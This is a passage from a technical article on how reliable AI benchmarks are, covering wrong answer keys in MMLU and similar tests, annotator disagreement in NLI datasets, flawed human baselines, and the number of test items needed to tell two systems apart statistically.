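*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) therefore relied on a sample. Fourteen experts re-examined 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and released the results as a corrected dataset called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Some errors were copying mistakes, where the original source gave B as the answer and MMLU recorded C. Other questions lacked information needed to answer them. The errors were unevenly spread. In Virology, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, so a model's Virology score means very little even if its overall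 MMLU score is informative.

The 6.49% includes faults other than wrong keys. A preprint of 1 December 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gives a better idea of how many keys are wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. They picked out the questions on which all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

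There were 69 such questions. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and Yue and Vance could not resolve the other six. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts preferred an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen.

One disputed question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer marked correct in the key was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models' answer follows from how economists calculate GDP. They count the purchase in consumer spending, then subtract the same amount as an import.

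MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and 29 were new. The 5,406 questions also included 51 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected but that the twelve models' answers did not unanimously contradict. That makes 114 known wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions.

The real number of wrong keys is probably higher. The models unanimously disagreed with 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, or 40%. If they also unanimously disagree with 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 found this way imply a total of about 157, or 2.9%. Even this may be too low, because experts probably noticed the more obvious errors, which models would also spot more easily.

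### Fifteen older benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues investigated whether the last few mistakes that models made on saturated benchmarks were real mistakes. They took fifteen well-known benchmarks, reduced the larger ones to random samples, and gave every question to several leading models of the time. They then inspected each question that at least one model had got wrong. They corrected recorded answers that were wrong and removed questions that were ambiguous, self-contradictory or otherwise badly made.

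The table shows the results for the fourteen text benchmarks. (The fifteenth uses images.)

| Kind of benchmark | Questions in the samples | Removed as badly made | Answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 benchmarks) | 1,312 | 76 (5.8%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Logic (3) | 600 | 9 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Reading tables (1) | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Reading comprehension (3) | 750 | 193 (25.7%) | 16 (2.1%) |
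| Pronouns (1) | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 0 |

The reading-comprehension sets, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, were by far the worst. Badly made questions made up between 16% and 34% of each sample and outnumbered wrong answers by twelve to one.

Many of these questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. A person might find such a question clear, but a program that compares answers with a fixed list will mark some acceptable ones wrong. Stanford AI Lab separates grading faults like this from ambiguous questions and wrong keys. In its example, a grader accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

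SQuAD 2.0 also has a problem with its unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote so that the benchmark could test whether a system recognises that a passage doesn't contain the answer. One worker apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Vendrow and colleagues applied a strict standard because they wanted benchmarks on which a perfect score is possible. Other reviewers might have kept some of the removed questions. But the team never inspected questions for which every model's answer matched the key, so they describe their counts as a lower bound.

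On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent mistakes. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model from January 2025 or earlier got everything right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Researchers who attribute the last few per cent of errors to bad labels can overlook failures like this one.

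Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, are broken.

### Using models to find wrong keys

Yue and Vance's rule gives reviewers very little to read, and nearly everything it flags is a real error. But it misses a wrong key if even one model gives a different answer from the rest. Suppose each of twelve models has a 93% chance of correctly answering a question whose key is wrong, and their mistakes are independent. All twelve will then be right only 42% of the time, close to the 40% of known errors that the rule flagged.

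A model's answer can also match a wrong key. The model may reproduce the misconception of the person who wrote the key, or its training data may have included the question and its recorded answer.

Vendrow and colleagues send a question to a reviewer if any model disagrees with the key. This rule misses fewer errors but creates much more work. If the weakest of Yue and Vance's twelve models had disagreed with the key on a tenth of the questions, reviewers would have had to read at least 540 questions under this rule instead of 69.

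A consensus can also be wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the questions, so that any match was a coincidence, the figure was 26% to 27%. The 64% to 74% figure probably overstates how often models share a real mistake, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

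On 134 MMStar questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions "candidates" and leave human reviewers to decide whether the key is wrong.

Unanimous answers to medical questions can often be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in three medical question sets. All eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers did not match the key. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers did not match the key. Some of the keys may have been wrong, but hardly enough to explain that figure.

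These results are compatible with Yue and Vance's. When all the models disagree with a key, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, and which is more likely depends on the test. Strong models seldom all make the same mistake on ordinary exam questions, so when they all disagree with the key, the key is usually wrong. They share many mistakes on questions at the limit of their knowledge, so consensus is least useful on expert-level tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which also contains errors.

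One way to make a consensus more informative, described in *Unanimously Wrong*, is to give the model retrieved evidence against its answer and ask the question again. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the consensus had been wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. A reviewer could first check the keys that the models still reject after seeing evidence for them, although most wrong answers also stay unchanged.

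Another method is to check which models get a question right. Models that do well on the whole test should usually do better on each question than models that do badly. If the pattern is reversed on one question, its key may be wrong. A Stanford team combined similar statistical checks with a language model that reviewed the flagged questions. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), up to 84% of the questions the team flagged in nine benchmarks were flawed.

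Benchmark makers who use official exams can sometimes check the answer key without using models, because exam boards reuse questions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) identified 31,312 groups of repeated questions in Taiwanese exams and found that the official answers differed in only 27. The researchers checked these 27 by hand and found two real contradictions. In 14 of the others, the answer depended on a figure missing from the extracted text.

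The comparison has to use the text of the answers, because exam boards reorder the options. When the same researchers first compared answer letters in another dataset, they found 322 apparent conflicts, of which only one was real. The method detects only inconsistent answers, so it misses a mistake that a board repeats every year. Even so, two contradictions in more than 31,000 groups suggest that professional exam boards make far fewer careless mistakes than the sources MMLU drew on.

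### What wrong keys do to a score

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key. Let *a* be a system's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its observed accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

Suppose 6% of the keys are wrong. A perfect system gets every sound question right and never matches a wrong key, so *a* is 100%, *m* is 0, and its score is 94%, the most a system can score through knowledge alone. A system that scores 96% must be matching at least a third of the wrong keys, which is a reason to suspect that it has seen the answers.

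The ceiling is higher if the faulty questions are merely unclear. If two options are equally defensible and the key lists one of them, a perfect system will match it about half the time. If 6% of a benchmark's questions are like this, the system would score about 97%.

If systems A and B have true accuracies of 91% and 90%, and each matches 10% of the wrong keys, A scores 86.1% and B scores 85.2%. Both scores are almost 5 points below true accuracy, but the gap between the systems shrinks only from 1 point to 0.94.

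If every question had only two possible answers, Dorner and Hardt's formula would put the gap at 0.88 points.

The worse system can come out ahead only if it matches wrong keys more often than the better one. If B matches 30% of them while A still matches 10%, B scores 86.4% and moves ahead. On a test of 1,000 questions, B gets 12 more marks than A on the 60 questions with wrong keys and about nine fewer on the other 940.

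In general, the two systems tie when the worse system's *m*, the share of wrong keys it matches, exceeds the better system's by (1 − *e*)/*e* times the true gap in accuracy. The table shows this difference in percentage points. If the difference is any larger, the worse system scores higher.

| Share of wrong keys | Score of a perfect system | True gap of 0.25 points | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 4 points |
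|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 12 | 49 | impossible |
| 6% | 94% | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.8 | 3 | 12 |

About 2% of the answer keys for Yue and Vance's MMLU questions are known to be wrong. At that rate, a one-point lead is fairly reliable, but quarter-point leads, which are common on saturated benchmarks, are much less reliable. If 25% of the keys were wrong, even a lead of several points could be due to those errors.

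Besides learning annotators' mistakes in training, a system may have memorised a published key, and it can then match nearly all of the key's wrong answers. Differences in *m* can also have a less suspicious cause. A weaker system may give the same wrong answer as the key because both reflect a popular misconception, while a stronger system answers correctly.

### Do rankings survive?

The strongest argument for tolerating errors is Dorner and Hardt's proof that collecting one label for each of many examples usually identifies the better of two systems more reliably than collecting fewer, cleaner labels. Moritz Hardt, who has since published a book on benchmarks, has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

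The arithmetic above supports this view if the systems match wrong keys about equally often. With 6% of keys wrong, the measured gap between two systems is then 6% smaller than the true gap, and roughly 13% more questions make up for the lost precision. Where questions are cheap, adding 130 to a test of 1,000 could well cost less than having experts recheck every key.

Errors in the answer key must not favour the worse system. Researchers can't assume this of a public test like MMLU, because its key may be in the training data of some models and not others.

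In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. A check of the answer keys flagged 125 questions, about 4%, as faulty. Removing them raised the models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their order. This looks at first like good evidence that rankings survive errors in the answer keys.

This is what the formula predicts when most models respond similarly to questions with wrong keys. But it is weak evidence about models with similar scores. Overall scores ranged from about 65% to 88%, so only very uneven errors could have reordered most of the models. The four leading models had overlapping 95% confidence intervals on every benchmark, so their order was uncertain before anyone removed a question.

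Removing a question that every model missed raises all the scores by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking. All twelve of the study's main models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions. The more of these there were among the 125 removed, the less the stable ranking shows about errors that favour one model over another. A language model, not clinicians, checked the answer keys, so some of the removed questions may have had correct keys.

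To decide which of two models is better, experts need to check the keys only for the questions that the models answer differently. When both give the same answer, they get the same mark, whatever the key is. If two models give different answers to a tenth of MMLU's questions, experts would have to check about 1,400 keys instead of 14,000. They should do this without knowing which model gave which answer, and include the questions where both models were marked wrong, since one of them may be right.

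## What counts as correct when careful readers disagree?

Experts can correct an answer key only if the question has a correct answer. As an example of a question without one, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say no, but Bowman and Dahl point out that many pedants and regulatory officials have argued for yes. Rechecking the label won't settle this disagreement. Readers can also legitimately disagree because they speak different dialects or make different reasonable assumptions about the situation a text describes.

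When careful readers disagree about an item, a benchmark maker can settle the answer with a rule, for instance by telling annotators that a burrito is never a sandwich. Agreement then rises, but the item now tests whether a system has learned the rule. Most makers of NLI datasets have preferred light instructions because they want to know what ordinary readers would infer.

### How common is legitimate disagreement?

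In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

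If disagreement were only noise, the answers to each pair should form one cluster around the true answer. The researchers held back ten answers per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one whose number of clusters was chosen to fit the data. On 20% of the pairs, the second model found another cluster with a weight above 0.2 (roughly a fifth of the answers). The extra clusters also tended to improve predictions of the held-back answers, so they didn't just reflect who happened to respond. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

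The 20% doesn't exactly measure how many items have a disputed label, because two clusters can both lie on the "true" side of the slider, one at "probably" and the other at "certainly". The researchers also chose pairs to balance the answers, so the sample doesn't exactly represent the datasets.

More context did not reduce disagreement. In a follow-up, people judged pairs of single words, pairs of sentences, or a sentence against a whole paragraph. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain some of the increase, but the evidence for separate clusters of answers did not weaken as context was added.

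Other tasks have the same problem. Bowman and Dahl report that in Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine, 36% of annotators' short answers differed significantly from the majority answer. This figure counts answers, not questions, so it isn't comparable with the 20%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

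The most detailed evidence comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). It consists mainly of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five labels agreed. In one, a person glides through the air with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The hundred new labels split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral". In another, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labels were "entailment", but 93 of the hundred new ones were "neutral".

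The majority label changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, which is at least 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. Because ChaosNLI contains only these selected items, its findings may not hold for ordinary NLI data, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026).

Even a hundred labels don't separate disagreement from carelessness. ChaosNLI's annotators had to pass an entry test, which about 40% of applicants failed, and the researchers repeatedly inserted check items whose answers were almost undisputed. Annotators still got only about 92% of these right. The seven "entailment" votes for the woman with headphones could therefore be mistakes, though an even split like the one about the parachute could not. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*,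 identified ten sources of disagreement. Some lie in the meaning of the sentences, while others are annotators' biases or side effects of the task's design.

### How a system can outscore its readers

A trained system can outscore people by learning which reading most annotators choose, because people taking the test report their own reading. Suppose readers split 70 to 30 on 20% of items and all agree on the rest. One person matches the majority on every clear item and on 70% of the contested ones, for an average score of 80 + 14 = 94%. A majority vote of five people finds the majority reading of a contested item 83.7% of the time, so it averages 96.7%. A system that always predicts the majority reading scores 100%.

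These figures assume that the benchmark's label matches what most readers would say. In practice, the label often comes from a vote of about five annotators, who sometimes pick a reading that only a minority of readers would choose. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Who takes the test | Score if the label is the true majority reading | Score if the label is a vote of five other people |
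|---|---|---|
| One person | 94.0% | 92.7% |
| A vote of five people | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| A system that predicts the majority | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The system beats the five people by 3.3 or 2.2 points, although it is no more accurate than they are on the clear items. Vega v2 beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE by 1.5 points. Nobody has measured how much of that lead came from contested items, but disagreement alone could produce a lead that large.

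ChaosNLI shows how much a comparison between models and people can depend on the labels. To estimate human performance, the researchers took 200 items from each part of the dataset and collected another hundred labels per item from a new group of people. The table compares the new group with RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tested on these items.

| Items | Who takes the test | Agreement with the original label | Agreement with the majority of the first hundred |
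|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | a second hundred people | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 74.9% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | a second hundred people | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 67.4% | 63.5% |

On the MNLI items, RoBERTa appears to do as well as a hundred people when scored against the original labels, but falls more than 22 points behind them when scored against better labels. The gap on the whole of MNLI would be far smaller, since these items are among its most disputed. But disputed items matter a great deal on a saturated benchmark, because the remaining errors are on items like these. The models in the study got about 90% of the items with the highest agreement right, while most scored below 60% on those with the lowest.

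GLUE provides similar evidence. Nangia and Bowman, who measured its human baseline, also compared people with systems on only the items where all five annotators agreed. Tedeschi and colleagues report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that this restriction shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. Some of that shift is automatic, because people do well on items that people find clear. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full test set. This suggests that they had gained from contested or mislabelled items, perhaps by learning quirks that the training and test sets shared.

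### How benchmark makers measured the human baselines

Tedeschi and colleagues audited the human baselines of SuperGLUE and SQuAD and found that the benchmarks' creators had measured them in very different ways. The table gives examples.

| Benchmark | Share of the test set that people answered | How answers became a score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3% | majority vote of five | $23.75 |
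| RTE | 17% | majority vote of five | $17.00 |
| WiC | 21% | average of individual scores | not reported |
| MultiRC | 100% | majority vote of four | not reported |
| ReCoRD | 100% | not reported | $3.60 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 100% | one person's answer compared with the others' | $9.00 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 100% | majority vote of about five | $10.50 |

Each of these differences can change who appears to be ahead. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions and scored 89%. A sample that small has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than any audited system's lead over people. The best system, ST-MoE-32B, scored 92.4%.

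The human score also depends on whether it comes from individual answers or a vote. In the example with 70–30 splits, replacing individual scores with a vote of five raises the human score by almost three points without anyone reading more carefully. WiC's human baseline of 80% is an average of individual scores, so it isn't comparable with RTE's 93.6%, which comes from a vote.

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced human scores on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the test at a higher rate of pay. They also found recorded answers that no careful reader could have guessed. The answer key for a MultiRC question about an art collector's age at death marks "At the age of 81" as true and "81" as false.

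To see how debatable WiC's items can be, the researchers gave six of them to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. The task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two phrases. WiC records "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces" as using the same sense, but 17 of the 24 respondents disagreed. The majority disagreed with the recorded answer on three of the six items, and individual answers matched it only 52% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are. WiC is also one of the tasks on which people still beat the leading systems, so debatable items don't always put the system ahead.

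Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Their audit shows that the old baselines are poor evidence either way, but it covers systems from 2022 and earlier, so it doesn't show how well the leading models of 2026 read. They recommend that benchmark makers train and pay people properly, describe who took part, and publish every individual answer, which would let anyone recalculate the human score under a different voting rule.

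Bowman and Dahl's analysis also suggests asking people what most readers would answer, instead of what they think themselves, so that people and the system do the same task. Researchers still compare systems with people who give their own answers. Kearns, for example, describes language models as "superhuman" on many benchmarks because they beat average human accuracy. By that standard, a system can be superhuman on the burrito question just by predicting that most people say no.

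### Four ways to handle contested items

In the talk on their paper, Bowman listed four options for deciding what counts as correct when careful readers disagree, with a dataset or a paper as an example of each. The options lead to different measurements.

| Remedy | What a good score shows | Main cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard contested items (SNLI) | the system agrees with readers where the meaning is clear | several labels per item, and the discarded items | language whose meaning is open to interpretation |
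| Accept several answers (SQuAD) | the system gives an answer that some readers would defend | enough annotators to find every defensible answer | the difference between a common reading and a rare one |
| Write options that avoid the dispute (Cosmos) | the system prefers a defensible reading to an indefensible one | more careful writing | difficulty, and tasks with fixed labels |
| Score the predicted distribution (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski) | the system knows how readers divide | many labels per item | a simple right or wrong answer |

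The simplest remedy is to discard disputed items, but a few labels don't identify them reliably. Suppose a benchmark maker keeps only items on which five annotators agree. About 17% of items on which readers in general split 70–30 will get through by chance. If annotators are right 92% of the time on clear items, as ChaosNLI's were, all five will be right on only 66% of them, so the maker will also discard about a third of the clear items. A looser rule keeps more clear items but also more disputed ones. SNLI required only a majority, so its development set included the 1,514 items with three-to-two majorities that ChaosNLI relabelled.

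*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues against discarding examples that readers disagree on, because disagreement about an inference is often a normal result of understanding language. The paper proposes that systems detect an ambiguous pair, write out its possible readings, and judge each one separately. If a pair depends on whether a burrito is a sandwich, a system would answer once for a broad sense of "sandwich" and once for a narrow one.

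Accepting any of several answers works well for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. In NLI, however, if two of the three labels count as correct, a system that guesses will be right two-thirds of the time. Jiang and de Marneffe had models predict every label that applies, which removes this advantage because a model must also leave out the labels that don't apply. Their models found more of the possible readings this way than with a fourth label, "complicated", for disputed items.

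If the debatable answer were placed among plainly wrong ones, the burrito item would become a choice between, for example, "Ed ate a sandwich" and "Ed ate nothing". Readers on both sides of the dispute would choose the sandwich, so the item would no longer test how the system distinguishes sandwiches from other food.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski favour the fourth remedy. They argue that an NLI system should predict how human judgments divide and pass that uncertainty on to the application using it, which may need to treat disputed inferences with caution. One objection is that a person can understand a sentence perfectly without knowing how many others would read it differently. A system does have to identify both readings before it can predict how readers will divide between them. But predicting a 70–30 split rather than a 50–50 one also requires knowledge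 about a population of readers, and the split could change with the population.

ChaosNLI scores predictions with the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Let *p* be the human distribution, *q* the system's prediction and *m* the average of the two. The distance is

√(½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*)),

where KL(*p*‖*m*) is the sum over the labels of *p* log(*p*/*m*).

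For the parachute item, *p* is 50% entailment and 50% neutral. Suppose one system predicts 90% entailment and 10% neutral:

1. The average *m* is 70% entailment and 30% neutral.
2. With natural logarithms, KL(*p*‖*m*) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087.
3. In the same way, KL(*q*‖*m*) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.116.
4. The mean of the two is 0.102, and its square root is 0.32.

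A second system that predicts 45% entailment and 55% neutral has a distance of only 0.04. Ordinary accuracy would reverse the ranking, because the recorded label is "entailment" and only the first system's top prediction matches it.

The average distance between the answers of two separate groups of a hundred people was 0.06 on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MNLI items. The best models of 2020 scored 0.22 and 0.31. Giving each label an equal probability would have scored 0.30 on the MNLI items, so no model beat a prediction that ignores the sentences. But the human figures come from groups, and one person can score much worse. Someone who answers "entailment" to the parachute item with complete certainty has a distance of 0.46, worse than either imaginary system. The human baseline for a distribution score should therefore be a group, and a system that falls short of it doesn't necessarily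 read worse than a person.

Newer models predict the distribution of human labels somewhat better after reasoning step by step, but mostly not because they reason about disagreement. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on ChaosNLI, before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. Reasoning brought the predicted distribution closer to the human one in 19 of 21 comparisons, sometimes while accuracy fell. For example, a Qwen3 model's accuracy on the MNLI items dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its average divergence (the square of the distance above) improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

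The researchers then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning text accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. Most of the remaining variation in divergence depended on which model read the text. The reasoning thus determined the top answer, while each model's existing tendencies largely determined how it spread probability over the labels. The study used open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently.

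Systems can do much better if they learn about particular annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, Learning with Disagreements, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and NLI. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's own label, or both. For the NLI dataset, the same four people labelled 500 MNLI items and could choose more than one label per item. One item pairs "yeah i can believe that" with the statement "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose "entailment" and two chose "neutral".

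Earlier editions scored distributions with cross-entropy, which has some odd properties, such as giving even a perfect prediction a nonzero score on a split item. For NLI, the organisers replaced it with a version of *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Under the basic form of this measure, the system that predicted 90–10 for the parachute item would score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

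A BERT-based system that learned from each annotator's labels separately got the best score on the NLI set, 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.60 for always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data. The top three teams overall all predicted individual annotators' labels, then combined them. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*), did this by showing a large language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other items.

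This is good evidence that disagreement is partly predictable, since random mistakes would not form a consistent pattern for each annotator. It is much weaker evidence that systems can predict how readers in general will disagree, because every annotator in the test sets also appeared in the training data. On the NLI set, the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. A system could therefore do well by learning the habits of four people. To test whether systems can predict disagreement among readers in general, organisers would have to score them on annotators absent from the training data, with enough annotators per item to estimate how a wider population would divide.

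## How many test items are needed to tell two systems apart?

Even if every item has a sound label, a benchmark can have too few items to meet Bowman and Dahl's criterion of statistical power. The number it needs depends on the size of the difference between the two systems and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Significance and power

A test set is a sample of the questions its makers could have collected from the same source, and a system would have scored a little higher or lower on a different sample. Two systems that are equally good on the source as a whole will therefore seldom get the same score on a particular test. Before concluding that the leader is better, a researcher can ask how often chance alone would produce a lead at least this large between equally good systems. That probability is the *p-value*. By convention, researchers call a lead *statistically significant*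 if its p-value is below 5%.

This convention limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that does exist, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test set of a given size can detect with that power.

In the earlier example, a 1,000-item test compares two systems with true accuracies of 91% and 90%, and exactly one of them is right on a tenth of the items. The better system will usually score higher, but its lead will be significant only about 17% of the time. For 80% power, the test would need about 7,800 items. If the 1,000-item test finds no significant difference, that is very weak evidence that the systems are equally good.

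### Why both systems should answer the same items

If two systems answer different samples of questions, one may score higher because its questions were easier. Giving both systems the same questions removes this kind of luck and lets the researcher make a *paired* comparison, item by item.

*McNemar's test* is the standard paired method for right-or-wrong answers. The table below shows the test applied to two open language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question successor to MMLU. The counts come from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) or follow from the scores given there.

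| | Qwen2.5-72B right | Qwen2.5-72B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ultiima-72B right | 6,497 | 787 |
| ultiima-72B wrong | 684 | 4,064 |

Ultiima scored 60.5% and Qwen 59.7%. The only evidence of which is better comes from the 1,471 *discordant items*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be like a fair coin toss. In 1,471 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half by about 19. Ultiima answered 787 of the discordant items correctly, about 51 more than half, which is 2.7 times the typical deviation.

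McNemar's test expresses this as

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts. Here the result is 103²/1,471, or 7.2. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 7.2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.007.

A researcher with only the two overall scores would have had to treat them as coming from separate samples. The p-value would then have been about 0.175, so the same lead would not have been statistically significant. In 40 comparisons between smaller models, Kotawala found that the unpaired method typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain "free" because it takes no new questions. The paired method does require item-by-item results, so it can't be used with a leaderboard that publishes only overall scores.

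### The sample-size formula

Let *d* be the share of discordant items and δ the true gap in accuracy, both written as fractions. Count an item as +1 if only system A gets it right, −1 if only system B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is δ, and their variance is *d* − δ². On a test of *N* items, the measured gap therefore has a *standard error*, its typical chance deviation from the true gap, of

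√((*d* − δ²)/*N*).

To be significant, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short about half of the time. For it to be large enough 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *N* gives

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

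Halving the accuracy gap between two systems roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to tell them apart. If the gap stays the same, halving the share of items that only one system gets right halves the number needed. Systems that make nearly the same mistakes are therefore easier to tell apart than systems with the same gap but unrelated mistakes.

The number of questions needed depends on the gap between two systems' scores and on how often they disagree, meaning that one answers correctly and the other doesn't. In the MMLU-Pro ranking, CalmeRys-78B led calme-2.4 by 0.10 points, and they disagreed on only 52 questions. A test would need about 34,000 questions to detect a gap like this with 80% power. Arcee-Blitz led Homer-Qwen2.5 by 0.08 points, but they disagreed on 2,888 questions, so a test would need about 2.7 million questions to detect that gap with the same power.

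A researcher planning a test has to estimate *d*. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the development set is a good guide. Across the systems on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, the rate at which two systems agreed on the development set correlated at 0.99 with their agreement rate on the test set.

### Does going from 98% to 98.1% take a hundred times more data?

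Bowman and Dahl compare two improvements in accuracy that each remove 5% of a system's errors, one from 80% to 81% and the other from 98% to 98.1%. They think a few thousand items are enough to detect the first, but the second needs "two orders of magnitude" more, and they cite Card and colleagues for this.

The second gap is a tenth of the first, so dividing by δ² multiplies *N* by a hundred. But systems that make few mistakes can differ on only a few items, which makes *d* smaller. The table applies the formula under several assumptions about *d*.

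| Comparison | Assumption about discordant items | *d* | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | typical of GLUE systems | 12.5% | 9,800 |
| 98% and 98.1% | shrink in proportion to errors | 1.25% | 98,000 |
| 98% and 98.1% | typical of GLUE systems | 1.6% | 125,000 |
| 98% and 98.1% | do not shrink | 12.5% | 980,000 |

The "typical" values come from a formula that Card and colleagues fitted to the predictions of ten strong systems on GLUE. It gives the expected share of items on which two systems agree as 0.414 + 0.582*a* − 0.466δ, where *a* is the weaker system's accuracy. With these values, the second comparison needs about 13 times as many items as the first. The factor would be ten if the share of items on which the systems disagree fell exactly in proportion to the error rate.

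The last row of the table, which gives a factor of a hundred, is impossible. Systems with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can differ on at most 3.9% of the items, and only if they share no errors. If *d* is 12.5% at the lower accuracies, the factor cannot exceed about 31. A factor of a hundred would require *d* to be 3.9% or less in both comparisons. If *d* were 3.9%, the systems would share most of their errors at around 80% accuracy and none at around 98%, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

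Bowman and Dahl's factor is therefore probably about ten times too high. Their figure of a few thousand items for the first comparison looks low, since the same GLUE formula gives about 4,300 items for a one-point gain from 92% but 9,800 for a one-point gain from 80%. Their practical warning still holds, because even the lower estimate for the second comparison is 98,000 items, and the largest test set in SuperGLUE has 10,000.

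### What GLUE could detect

Card and colleagues used the same approach to work out what gains GLUE's test sets could detect in May 2020. They also collected the gains reported in papers claiming a new best result, and used them to predict the size of the next gain on each task. The table shows the detectable, reported and predicted gains in percentage points.

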